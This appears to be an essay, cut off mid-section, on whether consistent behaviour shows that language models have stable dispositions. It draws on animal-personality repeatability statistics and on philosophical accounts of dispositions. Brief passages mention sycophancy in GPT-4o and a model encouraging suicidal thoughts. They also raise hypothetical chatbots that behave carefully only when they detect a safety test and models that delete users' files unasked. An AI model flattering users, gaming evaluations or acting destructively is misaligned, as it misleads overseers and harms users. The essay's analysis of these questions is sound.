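# Behavioural consistency across contexts as evidence that AI systems have stable dispositions

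## The question and the systems it concerns

Observers judge whether an animal, a person or a machine has a stable disposition partly by whether it behaves consistently across contexts. A disposition is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A trait, such as boldness or caution, is a broad disposition that shows in many behaviours. Context means everything that surrounds a system when it acts, including the task, the instructions and the earlier conversation. Biologists say that an animal has a personality when it differs from others of its kind in ways that persist over time and across contexts, and they measure this with a statistic called repeatability. Researchers now apply much the same test to AI systems, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They disagree about whether passing it would justify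 calling such a program cautious, honest or agreeable.

Many people already describe AI systems as having personality traits. In February 2026, some users of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, protested when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was about to retire it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, attributed the protests partly to the newer model's comparatively cold personality. Critics had earlier faulted a version of GPT-4o for being so agreeable that it was borderline sycophantic, flattering users and going along with them. By November, Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, was complaining that models from OpenAI and from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, hedge and raise small disagreements even where the right answer is a plain yes or no.

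Developers use the same vocabulary to describe what they set out to build. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described the company's most-used model as "warmer" than before. OpenAI also maintains the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a suite of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec, on subjects including honesty, personality and style.

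Psychologists have also tested the models with their own methods. A team led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind built a personality test for chatbots and applied it to 18 models, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025). It matters whether models can accurately be described as having personality traits. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, point to the everyday usability of the systems, safety assessments of how prone a model is to risky or harmful choices, and the growing body of research that uses models as stand-ins for human participants.

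In a study from November 2026, Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff, psychologists at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz in Germany, asked seven language models and 70 people to describe their own personalities in German. The models were ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 2 from Google, Orca 2 and Phi-3 from Microsoft, and Llama-3 from Meta. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, the questionnaires covered self-esteem and the Big Five, the broad dimensions that personality psychologists most often use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability (or its opposite, neuroticism). Open questions followed about interests, hopes for the future and typical behaviour under stress. The team questioned each model ten times, which gave 70 texts from models to compare with the 70 from people.

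The models' answers changed little from one round to the next. Osterholz says the models attribute "fairly stable personality profiles" to themselves, and those profiles were more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the human ones. Ten human raters also tended to score the models' texts higher on every trait examined, most of all on emotional stability.

This is evidence about self-description. The models wrote about what they typically do under stress, but nobody observed their behaviour under stress. *The Personality Illusion*, a paper that compared models' self-reports with their behaviour, found that the reports do not reliably predict it. The ten rounds also repeated the same questions, so the stability that Osterholz describes is stability under repetition, which is weaker than stability across contexts. The models were also old by the time the study came out, almost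 nine months after OpenAI's retirement date for GPT-4o.

### How a language model produces behaviour

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whether it is chatting, filling in a questionnaire or running commands on a computer. The model uses its weights, the numbers fixed by training, to compute a score for every possible next token given all the text so far. The software turns these scores into probabilities and samples one token, meaning it draws the token at random according to those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

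A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the model answers "yes" about 73 per cent of the time. Lower the temperature to 0.5 and the figure rises to 88 per cent; raise it to 2 and it falls to 62. The formula breaks down at exactly zero, where by convention the software just takes the token with the highest score.

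The same weights and the same question can give different answers on different occasions. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports an experiment in which three OpenAI models each took a Big Five questionnaire 20 times. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-4o averaged 4.27 out of 5 for agreeableness, with a standard deviation of 0.32 across the repetitions. Changing the temperature altered the spread of the scores but had little effect on the averages. Meyer and colleagues set the temperature to zero in their own tests to remove sampling noise.

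The weights get their values in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and web forum conversations continue. Predicting text about people takes some grasp of how people behave. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story about a man whose ex-colleague asks him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. Anthropic's pre-trained model continued the story by having him write a lukewarm reference. The paper compares a model at this stage to an author who has to understand many characters.

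To turn such a model into a chatbot, developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's turns. The text the model receives is called the prompt. It often begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the developer or from a business that has built a product on the model. The second phase of training, called post-training, adjusts the weights to bring the Assistant's replies closer to what the developer wants, for instance by reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and making harmful ones less likely.

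The character that a model presents is its persona. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant, a character, from the model that generates the character's lines, although they are unsure how much of a system's behaviour this picture explains. Instructions can replace one persona with another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to have three models play 275 roles, including consultant and ghost. Users can do something similar from a menu. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists ChatGPT presets that include "Friendly", "Candid" and "Quirky".

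An instance is a single conversation or task that a model is running, with its own preceding text. Many instances can run on the same weights at once, and in ordinary use a conversation does not change the weights. So when a model behaves differently in two instances, the difference comes from the preceding text or from randomness in sampling the output.

A model's behaviour can depend heavily on the text that came before. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, covers 23 models from ten organisations, and some of them moved substantially away from their usual persona as the session went on. Some models drifted almost at once, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. This makes it less clear what a tester has tested. Meyer and colleagues counted each of their 56 models as a single respondent, but they say that what makes up a "model individual" is an open question.

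### Rewording and change of situation

A test of consistency varies the context and looks for what stays the same, so a lot depends on what the tester varies.

A rewording changes the phrasing or layout of a request but not its meaning. "Should I put all my savings into this one company?" and "Is it a good idea to put all my savings into this one company?" ask for the same advice. If a model warns against the plan under the first phrasing and encourages it under the second, the user's situation doesn't explain the difference. Researchers call this prompt sensitivity.

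A change of situation alters the task or the circumstances in a way that could give a reason to act differently. Suppose the user adds that a pension already covers every expense. If the model now gives a more relaxed answer, it might be just as cautious as before but responding to a smaller risk. A tester who counted the two answers as inconsistent would be mistaken, or at least would be using "inconsistent" in a sense that has little to do with whether the model is cautious.

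Lu and colleagues found that changes of situation have a large effect on a model's persona. Coding, how-to questions and other bounded tasks kept their models in the default Assistant persona, while emotional disclosures from the user, or pressure on the model to reflect on its own workings, reliably moved them away from it. A change of situation may give a model a reason to behave differently, but that doesn't make whatever it then does reasonable. In one conversation, a simulated user's distress gave Llama 3.3 70B a good reason to change its tone, but the model ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

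The two kinds of change are not always easy to tell apart. If someone rephrases a request angrily, the request stays the same but the wording adds information about the person asking, so a tester has to decide which kind of change it is.

### The argument and its converse

Set out in steps, the reasoning from consistency to disposition runs like this:

1. If a system behaves alike across many contexts, and differently from other systems in those contexts, something lasting in it explains this.
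2. Such a lasting property is a stable disposition.
3. Some AI systems behave this way.

So those systems have stable dispositions.

The first premise includes a comparison with other systems because a context can produce uniform behaviour by itself. If every model gets a sum right, the sum is enough to explain the answers, without reference to any particular model's character. The second premise is needed because a critic could accept that something lasting lies behind a model's questionnaire answers but deny that it is caution or agreeableness. It might be only a response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the question. The third premise is empirical, and most of the experiments in this field bear on it.

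Researchers do reason this way. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, a 2026 review, covers work with the Myers-Briggs scheme, which sorts people into sixteen types. In one study it summarises, ChatGPT-3.5 tested as one type, Claude 3 Opus as another, and Gemini and Grok both as a third, and the results held up on retesting. The review infers from reproducible, model-specific patterns like these that training data, architecture and alignment procedures give a model distinctive behavioural tendencies.

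The converse inference is that if a system's behaviour varies from context to context, it has no stable disposition. Premises 1 to 3 don't imply this without the further premise that a system with a stable disposition would have behaved alike across the contexts in question. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (2025), from Tianjin University in China, found that models' answers were inconsistent across variants of the same questionnaire item and highly sensitive to wording. It concluded from this that the personality traits of language models are "input-driven" and lack the fixed character of human ones.

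The review and the Tianjin study reach nearly opposite conclusions, but their findings could both be correct because they concern different kinds of variation. The review relies on evidence that responses stay stable when a tester repeats a questionnaire, while the Tianjin study relies on evidence that they change when a tester rewords one.

Other researchers do not rely on either inference alone. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) checked models' answers to personality tests against six defining characteristics of personality and judged that the answers fully met none of them. Meyer and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the profiles that others have published, but they caution against concluding too early that language models have no dispositions. They point out that the tests were made for humans, and that an item such as "I like to go to parties" may not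 suit a system without a body.

The dispute is about what these systems tend to do. One GPT-4o user whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes wrote of the model, "He understood", which credits it with an inner life as well as warmth. The argument from consistency does not address whether models have an inner life. A model could have a stable disposition to answer cautiously whether or not it is conscious, so proof of that disposition would not settle whether it is conscious.

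## How biologists test for personality in animals

Biologists also infer dispositions in animals from consistent behaviour, though the consistency they require can be modest. According to Wilson (2018), in *How should we interpret estimates of individual repeatability?*, the usual definition of animal personality requires differences that are "repeatable across time and/or context", so a researcher can report personality after testing animals several times in a single setting. The animals must also differ from each other, so a cricket that hides for a long time whenever something startles it has a personality in this sense only if other crickets in the population reliably hide for shorter or longer.

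Biologists have not settled on what the field's terms mean. *Terminology use in animal personality research*, which combines a questionnaire with a literature review, found that the 430 participating researchers disagreed about how to define animal personality and how to interpret repeatability, the main statistic in the field.

To test for personality, biologists tell individual animals apart, measure the same behaviour several times in each, and calculate how much of the variation is between animals and how much is within each animal.

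### Repeatability

Repeatability, written R, is the share of all variation in a behaviour that is due to lasting differences between individuals:

R = variance among individuals / (variance among individuals + variance within individuals)

Variance is the average squared distance from a mean. Variance among individuals is large when the animals' average scores differ widely, and variance within individuals is large when each animal's scores are spread widely around its own average.

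Suppose a researcher puts a strange object into the cages of some birds on several days and scores how closely each bird approaches it. The birds' averages have a variance of 3, and each bird's daily scores vary around its own average with a variance of 5. Repeatability, the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between birds, is then R = 3 / (3 + 5) = 0.375. The rest comes from day-to-day variation within each bird's scores, including measurement error. This would be an ordinary result, since MacKay and Haskell (2015), in *Consistent Individual Behavioral Variation*, cite a 2009 meta-analysis (a pooling of many earlier studies) in which the average repeatability of behaviour was 0.37.

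R is also the expected correlation between two observations of the same individual. If R is 0.375 and a bird scores 4 points above the group's mean today, the best guess for tomorrow is 1.5 points above the mean (0.375 × 4). A typical animal personality therefore makes single acts only slightly predictable, but an average over many observations is a more reliable guide.

Repeatability (R) runs from 0, where there are no consistent differences between individuals, to 1, where each individual does exactly the same thing every time and individuals differ from one another. Nakagawa, Westneat and colleagues, in *Understanding different types of repeatability and intra-class correlation*, put most behaviours between roughly 0 and 0.8. They trace the statistic to engineers, who wanted to know, for instance, how accurately a machine fills bottles. If repeated measurements of the same screw vary,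 the variation is measurement error. An animal's behaviour also changes with hunger or the weather, so a low R doesn't necessarily mean the measurements were inaccurate.

*Among‐individual behavioural variation in the ornamental red cherry shrimp, Neocaridina heteropoda* gives the two variances for real animals. For the distance that the shrimp travelled in one test, the variance was 0.616 among individuals and 0.368 within them, so R = 0.616 / 0.984 = 0.626, which indicates marked personality. For how long the same shrimp delayed over food, the variance among individuals was zero, so R was also zero and the measure showed no personality.

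*Active crocodiles are less sociable* reports on 118 estuarine crocodiles monitored over ten years. Repeatability was 0.37 for daily activity but only 0.13 for sociability. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether crocodiles have personalities without specifying the behaviour.

### Time, contexts and links between behaviours

An animal can be consistent in several ways, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It is consistent over time if it keeps its rank among its companions when a researcher repeats the same test, and consistent across contexts if it keeps its rank when the conditions change. Different behaviours may also be correlated, as when the more aggressive animals are also the more active ones. Biologists call such a correlation a behavioural syndrome.

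MacKay and Haskell use "context" for a functional category of behaviour, such as feeding, mating or parental care, and "situation" for the conditions at a particular time, such as a high risk from predators. They add that the literature does not always follow this distinction. For example, Mathejczyk, Knief and colleagues (2026), in *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster*, use "situation" for the sum of all the environmental features in which an animal performs a task. Behavioural categories and environmental conditions both fall under context in the broad sense, so two studies that report "consistency across contexts" may have varied quite different things.

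Consistency over time is the easiest kind to test, but researchers seldom test it for long. Wuerz and Krüger (2015), in *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches*, note that most studies measure each animal only twice, and that only 9 per cent of the work in the 2009 meta-analysis covered more than a year. They followed their own finches from about eight weeks of age to just over a year and tested five behaviours, twice at each of three stages of life. Fearlessness, which they measured by how a bird goes motionless as if a predator had caught it, had a repeatability of 0.52 across all six rounds, compared with 0.03 for boldness towards a strange object. Wuerz and Krüger suspect that the boldness figure is low partly because the object changed between rounds.

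The finches' behavioural syndrome was much less durable than their fearlessness. Among young adults, the more active birds were also more aggressive (a correlation of 0.49) and less willing to approach a strange object (−0.56). Neither younger nor fully mature birds showed this pattern, and among the young adults it came mainly from the females. Syndromes can also differ by place, and MacKay and Haskell mention that activity is correlated with aggression in some populations of stickleback, a small fish, but not in others. So finding that bold animals in one group are also aggressive does not show that boldness and aggression are one trait.

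To test whether behaviour is consistent across contexts, Mathejczyk and colleagues changed one feature of fruit flies' surroundings at a time. They tested 400 flies at 23°C and 32°C, in light and in darkness, and in round and Y-shaped arenas. Most of the flies were more active at the higher temperature, but the slow ones remained slow compared with the rest. The correlation between a fly's walking speeds at the two temperatures was about 0.8. When the shape of the arena changed, the correlation fell to 0.09, so a fly's speed in the round arena barely predicted its speed in the Y-shaped one.

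The group average was a poor guide to how consistent individual flies were. Temperature changed the average a great deal, but the flies kept nearly the same ranking. Changing the arena had little effect on the average but altered the ranking substantially, although the share of time that a fly spent walking still correlated modestly between arenas. Overall, the flies were more consistent when the team repeated a test than when it changed the surroundings.

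A wild animal's surroundings include other animals. For *Consistency and flexibility of character in free-ranging male African elephants across time* (2024), O'Connell-Rodwell, Berezin and colleagues watched 34 male elephants at a waterhole in Etosha National Park, Namibia, over five field seasons. They recorded 66 types of act, from rubbing against another elephant to charging at one, and grouped them into ten categories. An "event" began when elephants entered the clearing and ended when they had all left. The team calculated repeatability for individuals and for events. Event repeatability is the share of variation that comes from differences between events, and it is high when elephants at the same event behave alike but differently from those at other events.

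| Behaviour | R for individual | R for event |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting itself (such as resting its trunk) | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Affiliation | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Dominance (displacing another elephant) | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Aggression | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Anxious acts directed at itself | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Relaxed acts in a group | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Retreat | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Differences between gatherings explained half of the variation in how often elephants retreated, and differences between individuals explained almost none. This is as expected, because an elephant mostly retreats when another one threatens it. Some males were reliably more aggressive than others, but the gathering still explained about twice as much of the variation in aggression as the individual did. More than half of that variation was not explained by the individual, the gathering or the year.

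The team then examined which companions affected the elephants' behaviour. When young males were present, older males were friendlier and displaced others more often. When the most dominant and best-connected male was also present, the others were less aggressive and less anxious than when only older males were present. Males in musth, a reproductive state reputed to make elephants highly aggressive, had surprisingly little influence.

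O'Connell-Rodwell and colleagues conclude that the male elephants have distinct characters and also adapt to their company. That seems right, and it is a reason not to infer from variable behaviour that an animal has no stable disposition. An elephant that is aggressive among its peers and mild in front of the dominant male may have a stable disposition to act differently depending on who is there. The low figure for individuals does not rule this out.

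### From captivity to the wild

Much of the evidence for animal personality comes from wild animals that researchers have caught and tested in captivity. Fisher, James and colleagues (2015), in *Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others*, checked whether behaviour in such tests matches behaviour in the wild. They tagged wild field crickets in north-west Spain, filmed them at their burrows, and repeatedly caught the same crickets to test them indoors.

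Biologists measured shyness, activity and exploration in crickets, both in the laboratory and in the wild. For shyness, they timed how long a cricket took to come out of a plastic tube in the laboratory, and how long it took to come back out of its burrow in the wild after a person walked past. For activity, they recorded its movement around a box in the laboratory and how many times it left a burrow in a day. For exploration, they counted how many different parts of the box it entered in one minute and how many different burrows it visited in a day.

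| Trait | R in the laboratory | R in the wild | Did the laboratory score predict the wild one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shyness | 0.25 | 0.06 | No |
| Activity | 0.32 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Exploration | 0.29 | 0.12 | Weakly, just short of statistical significance |

Crickets that were slow to leave the tube in the laboratory were no slower than others to leave their burrows in the field. Lasting differences between crickets explained hardly any of the variation in shyness in the field, although in the laboratory shyness had looked about as good a personality trait as the other two. Fisher and colleagues suggest that shyness may depend heavily on context, or that the two tests may measure different things, with the tube test measuring a reaction to the stress of captivity.

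The laboratory data also leave out the 41 per cent of trials in which the cricket did not leave the tube within half an hour. The team had a good reason to exclude them, since giving every such cricket the same maximum score would have made it look perfectly consistent. But these trials presumably showed the shyest behaviour, so the analysis is missing one end of the range.

Testing animals only in the laboratory can also miss real differences in behaviour. *Crickets in Context* compared two types of male Pacific field cricket and found that one type spent more time burrowing under the grass in the field, although the two types were equally likely to burrow in the laboratory.

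Activity did carry over, even though moving around a box for less than half an hour is not much like coming and going between burrows all day. Fisher and colleagues suggest that activity may reflect something more basic, such as how fast a cricket's body uses energy at rest. If they are right, the results of the activity tests agreed because they had the same underlying cause, and how similar the tests looked mattered less. The two shyness tests looked far more alike, since both measured how long a cricket took to leave a refuge.

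### When the surroundings create the difference

Even a high repeatability in the wild may come from lasting differences in the animals' surroundings rather than in the animals themselves. Biologists call this pseudo-repeatability. For example, a population might live on patches of land, some rich in food and some poor, with animals rarely moving between them. If well-fed animals are bolder, those on the rich patches will be bolder every time anyone measures them, and R will be high. But an animal that moved to another patch might soon behave like its new neighbours.

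Suppose that differences in where the birds in the earlier example live account for 2 of the variance of 3 among them. If the researcher gives all the birds time to adjust to identical surroundings and then tests them there, the variance among individuals falls to 1, and R falls from 0.375 to 1 / (1 + 5), or about 0.17.

Wilson, who uses the example of the patches, says that researchers interpret R in two ways. Some treat it as the proportion of variation in a data set that lies between individuals, whatever the cause. On this interpretation, the patches are one of the reasons the animals differ, and nothing is wrong with the higher figure. Others want R to capture only intrinsic, lasting differences caused by genes or by irreversible effects of development (even clonal fish, which share all their genes, can differ from one another). On this interpretation, the patches have inflated the result.

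Wilson thinks that neither reading is wrong and that a trait has no single "true" repeatability (R). A researcher who removes the effect of the patches gets a valid estimate of how repeatable the behaviour would be if all the animals lived in the same environment. But that environment may not exist, and an animal's surroundings sometimes depend on its own traits. In a territorial species, an animal may hold a rich patch because it inherited the traits that win fights. Removing the effect of the patch would then also remove some of the difference between the animals themselves.

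The choice of reading matters, however, for the argument from consistency to disposition. That argument needs something lasting in the system itself, which R would show only on the second reading, and calculating R doesn't establish that the differences are intrinsic. Wilson writes that "correlations cannot prove causation just because they are intra-class correlations", which is the statistical term for repeatabilities. Better evidence comes from changing the surroundings, or at least from measuring them and accounting for them in the analysis.

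A chatbot can have surroundings of this kind too. If one company's product always runs with instructions to be brief and another's with instructions to be friendly, the two will differ reliably. Someone who can test only the products cannot tell whether the models' weights differ in the same way.

The problem is greatest in animals that hardly move. Briffa and Greenaway (2011), in *High In Situ Repeatability of Behaviour Indicates Animal Personality*, studied beadlet anemones in rock pools on the south-west coast of England. They squirted sea water from a syringe at each anemone, which made it pull in its tentacles, and timed how long it took to open fully again. They tested each of 65 anemones three times within three weeks.

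Their calculation for the anemones shows how researchers get R from raw data. An analysis of variance gave 96,437.7 for the differences among individuals and 5,865.0 for the scatter within them. The first figure is too large because the anemones' averages, each based on three measurements, would differ somewhat by chance even if all the animals were the same. So the researcher subtracts the scatter and divides by the number of measurements per animal to get the variance among individuals: (96,437.7 − 5,865.0) / 3 = 30,190.9. R is then 30,190.9 / (30,190.9 + 5,865.0), or 0.84, more than twice the average for animal behaviour.

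But each anemone stayed in its own spot throughout. Briffa and Greenaway could use only those they found again in the same place, so they may have selected the least mobile ones. One anemone might sit in a strong current and another in a sheltered corner, and this alone could make one of them reliably slower to reopen. At one of the two shores, the team measured the water temperature beside each anemone. When they adjusted for temperature, R was 0.90. When they included the variation due to temperature in the total variation, R was 0.62. Both figures are high, so temperature alone does not explain the result. They did not measure currents, waves, food or predators, and they say that any of these could have contributed.

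Fisher and colleagues note that the same species later showed only intermediate repeatability in the laboratory, where such differences between pools are absent. The repeatability of 0.84 in the field probably reflects differences between the pools as well as between the anemones, but the field data are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

Nakagawa and colleagues warn that repeatability measured over a short period tends to overestimate lifelong consistency, because the animal's surroundings have not had time to change. For example, an animal measured on consecutive days may be equally well fed and in the same weather both times.

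The way a researcher scores a behaviour can also create a spurious difference. Biologists often divide a measurement by body weight to compare large and small animals fairly. Wilson simulated a thousand sets of data on a trait that differed between animals only because their weights did. After division by weight, the trait had a typical repeatability of 0.40 and was statistically significant in every set, because the division had carried repeatable differences in weight into the score. When he left the trait undivided and entered weight as a separate variable, repeatability correctly dropped to 0.007.

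### What R cannot detect

R describes a population, so it can change even when no individual animal becomes more or less consistent. The birds in the example have a variance of 3 among them and 5 within. If the researcher adds birds from a much bolder population, the variance among individuals might rise to 15, and R would rise to 15 / 20, or 0.75. If the researcher instead selects very similar birds, with a variance of only 0.5 among them, R falls to about 0.09.

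Repeatability (R) depends as much on variation within individuals as on differences between them. *A guide for studying among-individual behavioral variation from movement data* (Hertel, Niemelä and colleagues, 2020) therefore advises against using R to judge whether one group has larger individual differences than another. A group may have a higher R only because its members' behaviour fluctuates less. R also doesn't measure how consistent any particular animal is, as O'Connell-Rodwell and colleagues point out about their elephants. Nakagawa and colleagues describe what it measures as "relative, not absolute, consistency".

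The extreme case is a population whose members all share a tendency equally. Suppose that every bird has the same average, and that each bird's scores scatter around it with a tiny variance of 0.01. Every bird is extremely reliable. Yet the variance among individuals is zero, so R = 0 / (0 + 0.01) = 0. Birds that behaved erratically around a shared average, with a variance of 100, would also get zero. (If the scatter vanished altogether, the formula would give 0 / 0, which has no value.)

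So repeatability can be zero even when all the animals share a strong disposition. When Briffa and Greenaway squirted water at them, the anemones pulled in their tentacles. That disposition is as clear as any in the study, but it does not affect R because it does not distinguish one anemone from another. R measures only the differences in how long they stayed closed. Similarly, the fruit flies' tendency to move more in the warmth shows in the group's average, but to the extent that all the flies share it equally, it adds nothing to the variance among them.

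Language models could easily be in this position. Horn complained about needless hedging in models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If every model hedged to the same degree, the repeatability of hedging across models would be zero, even though they all tended to hedge. To detect a shared disposition, a tester has to make a different comparison. For example, they could compare the models with a different kind of system, or compare one model's behaviour with and without whatever triggers the tendency.

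The test also assumes very little about minds. An anemone has no brain, only a diffuse net of nerves, and Briffa and Greenaway say that the sensory cells of its phylum have the simplest structure of any in multicellular animals. They suggest that personality may be especially pronounced in animals with simple nervous systems, which may be less able to adjust their behaviour. They also mention evidence of highly repeatable behaviour in single-celled organisms without a nucleus, the group that includes bacteria. MacKay and Haskell remark that there is no unit of fear, and that researchers who call an animal fearful are interpreting what it does. Briffa and Greenaway obtained their figure of 0.84 using a syringe, a stopwatch and nail varnish, which they dabbed on the rock so that they could find the same anemone again.

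## What it means to have a disposition

An anemone that pulls in its tentacles when water hits it has that disposition even when nothing is touching it. A disposition concerns what something would do, and observers see only a small part of that. The second premise of the argument from consistency is that the lasting property behind a system's consistent behaviour is a stable disposition. Whether this is true depends on what a disposition is, which philosophers have mostly studied using things that have no psychology, such as glasses and wires.

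The simplest answer is the simple conditional analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) traces to Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine, among others:

An object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

By this definition, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a language model is cautious about money if it would warn a user who planned to put all their savings into one company. The definition is convenient for testers, who only have to create the condition and see whether the response follows. Its critics have found three kinds of case in which this test gives the wrong answer.

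### Masks, mimics and finks

A glass wrapped in packing material doesn't break when struck, but most people would say it is still fragile. The packing masks the disposition by stopping the blow from breaking the glass, without changing the glass itself. A system prompt can do much the same to a language model. Suppose a model tends to warn people about risky investments, and a bank runs it with an instruction never to add warnings. The bank's customers get no warnings, but the model's weights are unchanged, and the warnings return when the instruction is removed.

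A mimic produces the behaviour associated with a disposition in something that lacks the disposition. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. Someone nearby who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. A developer could get a similar effect by telling a somewhat careless model to play an anxious accountant. The model would warn people about their savings in one conversation after another, and a tester who didn't know about the instruction would attribute the warnings to the model's own caution.

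A fink is something that changes a disposition in response to a test for it. In an example by C. B. Martin, a device on a dead electrical wire senses when a conductor is about to touch it and makes the wire live. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor approaches, so that nobody who tests the wire finds it live. Similarly, a company's chatbot could be careless except when tested, if its software passed ordinary questions to a careless model but switched to a careful one whenever a question looked like part of a safety test.

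A single model that recognises tests and behaves better in them only loosely matches the case of a disposition that vanishes when tested, because its weights don't change when the test begins. The signs of a test work more like packing material, which keeps a fragile glass from breaking but leaves it fragile. An instance of the model, however, can change during a test, because the preceding text is part of it. If a questionnaire opens by asking a model whether it is careful and the model answers yes, that answer becomes part of the text from which it computes every later reply. This might make the later replies more careful, in which case the questionnaire would have produced some of the caution it measured.

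A system may behave inconsistently because something masks a disposition by stopping it from showing, so inconsistency alone doesn't prove that the disposition is absent. Consistent behaviour can also mislead if a mimic, such as an instruction, produces the behaviour without the disposition. Cautious answers in a hundred contexts prove little about the model if the same instruction was present in all of them. The obvious remedy is to remove the suspected mask or mimic and test again. Someone who can run the weights without the system prompt can do this, but a customer of the finished product usually can't.

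The philosophers Choi and Gundersen deny that these cases refute the simple analysis. They argue that a packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not to break when struck. These are different dispositions, and the simple analysis gives the right answer about both. On this approach, the bank's model is not disposed to warn people, only to warn them when the bank's instruction is absent.

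Lewis's objection to this kind of reply starts from an exact duplicate of Martin's dead wire with no device attached. The duplicate is plainly dead. If the original counts as live, two identical wires differ in whether they are live, and Lewis thought that things with the same intrinsic properties, under the same laws of nature, must have the same dispositions. Philosophers have to imagine exact duplicates, but developers make them whenever they copy a model's weights. By Lewis's principle, a copy that runs with the bank's instruction and a copy that runs without it have the same dispositions. (Lewis was not entirely steady on this. About the packed glass he leaned towards the same answer as Choi and Gundersen, which is hard to square with his own principle.)

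Lewis's definition adds a causal condition. An object is disposed to do M in C if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would jointly cause it to do M. This handles the live wire that goes dead when touched, because the wire would have conducted electricity if it had kept its free electrons. It doesn't handle the packed glass, which keeps its molecular structure when struck and still doesn't break. Gebharter (2021) writes in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

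This dispute matters less to a tester than one might expect. Both sides can agree that the model warns people without the instruction and doesn't warn them with it. They disagree about which of these facts to call its disposition, so a tester who reports the behaviour and the conditions has left nothing out.

Manley and Wasserman propose another account, on which an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C, where each case specifies everything that could causally affect the outcome. A glass wrapped in packing is still fragile because it would break under enough of the ways it could be struck. The definition also allows for degrees, so one model is more disposed to warn people than another if it would do so in a larger share of cases.

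This suits language models well, since a tester can run one through thousands of cases and count the results. But the result depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a model warns people in 95 per cent of conversations without the bank's instruction and in 5 per cent of conversations with it. If a tenth of the test conversations contain the instruction, the model warns people in 86 per cent of them (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 5). If half contain it, the same model warns people in 50 per cent. Manley and Wasserman let the suitable proportion depend partly on the context in which someone attributes the disposition, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such proportions are extremely difficult even to make sense of, because so many things affect the weight of each case.

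### Broad dispositions and probable ones

Most metaphysicians accept that a single disposition can show in several ways, and they call such dispositions multi-track. Fragility is an example, since fragile things break when someone strikes, twists or shakes them. Traits such as caution would also have to be multi-track. A cautious model might warn a user about an investment, ask before it deletes a file, and give a range when it can't support an exact figure.

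Not every list of behaviours reflects a single disposition, however. The Encyclopedia's example is "poisonous", which covers different dispositions, such as being poisonous to people, to dogs or to birds. "Cautious" could also cover several dispositions. A model that is careful about medicines and a model that is careful about money may have nothing in common except the adjective. Biologists have met the same difficulty with boldness and aggression. Only evidence from several kinds of task can show whether the behaviours are correlated.

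A disposition can produce different behaviour in different conditions. An electron, for example, experiences a different force at each distance from another charge, and this variation is part of what it means for the electron to have its charge. The stable patterns that psychologists call if-then profiles are another example.

Some dispositions are also probabilistic. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson influentially define the causal basis of a disposition as the property that, together with the stimulus, is sufficient for the behaviour. For a probabilistic disposition, that property is sufficient for a certain chance of the behaviour. Nearly all of a language model's dispositions are probabilistic when its output is sampled. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of warning someone about a risky plan, the chance that it does so in all of ten conversations is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. One missing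 warning in ten is therefore to be expected, and it doesn't refute the claim that the model is disposed to warn people.

How likely a behaviour must be to count as a disposition depends on what the behaviour is. Nobody would say a model is disposed to hedge because it hedged once in a thousand replies. But if it deleted a user's files unasked once in a thousand tasks, most people would want to know, and would probably call that a disposition.

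### A pattern, a rational agent or a cause

These definitions don't settle what someone is claiming when they call a system cautious or honest. There are three main views, and consistency is evidence of something different under each.

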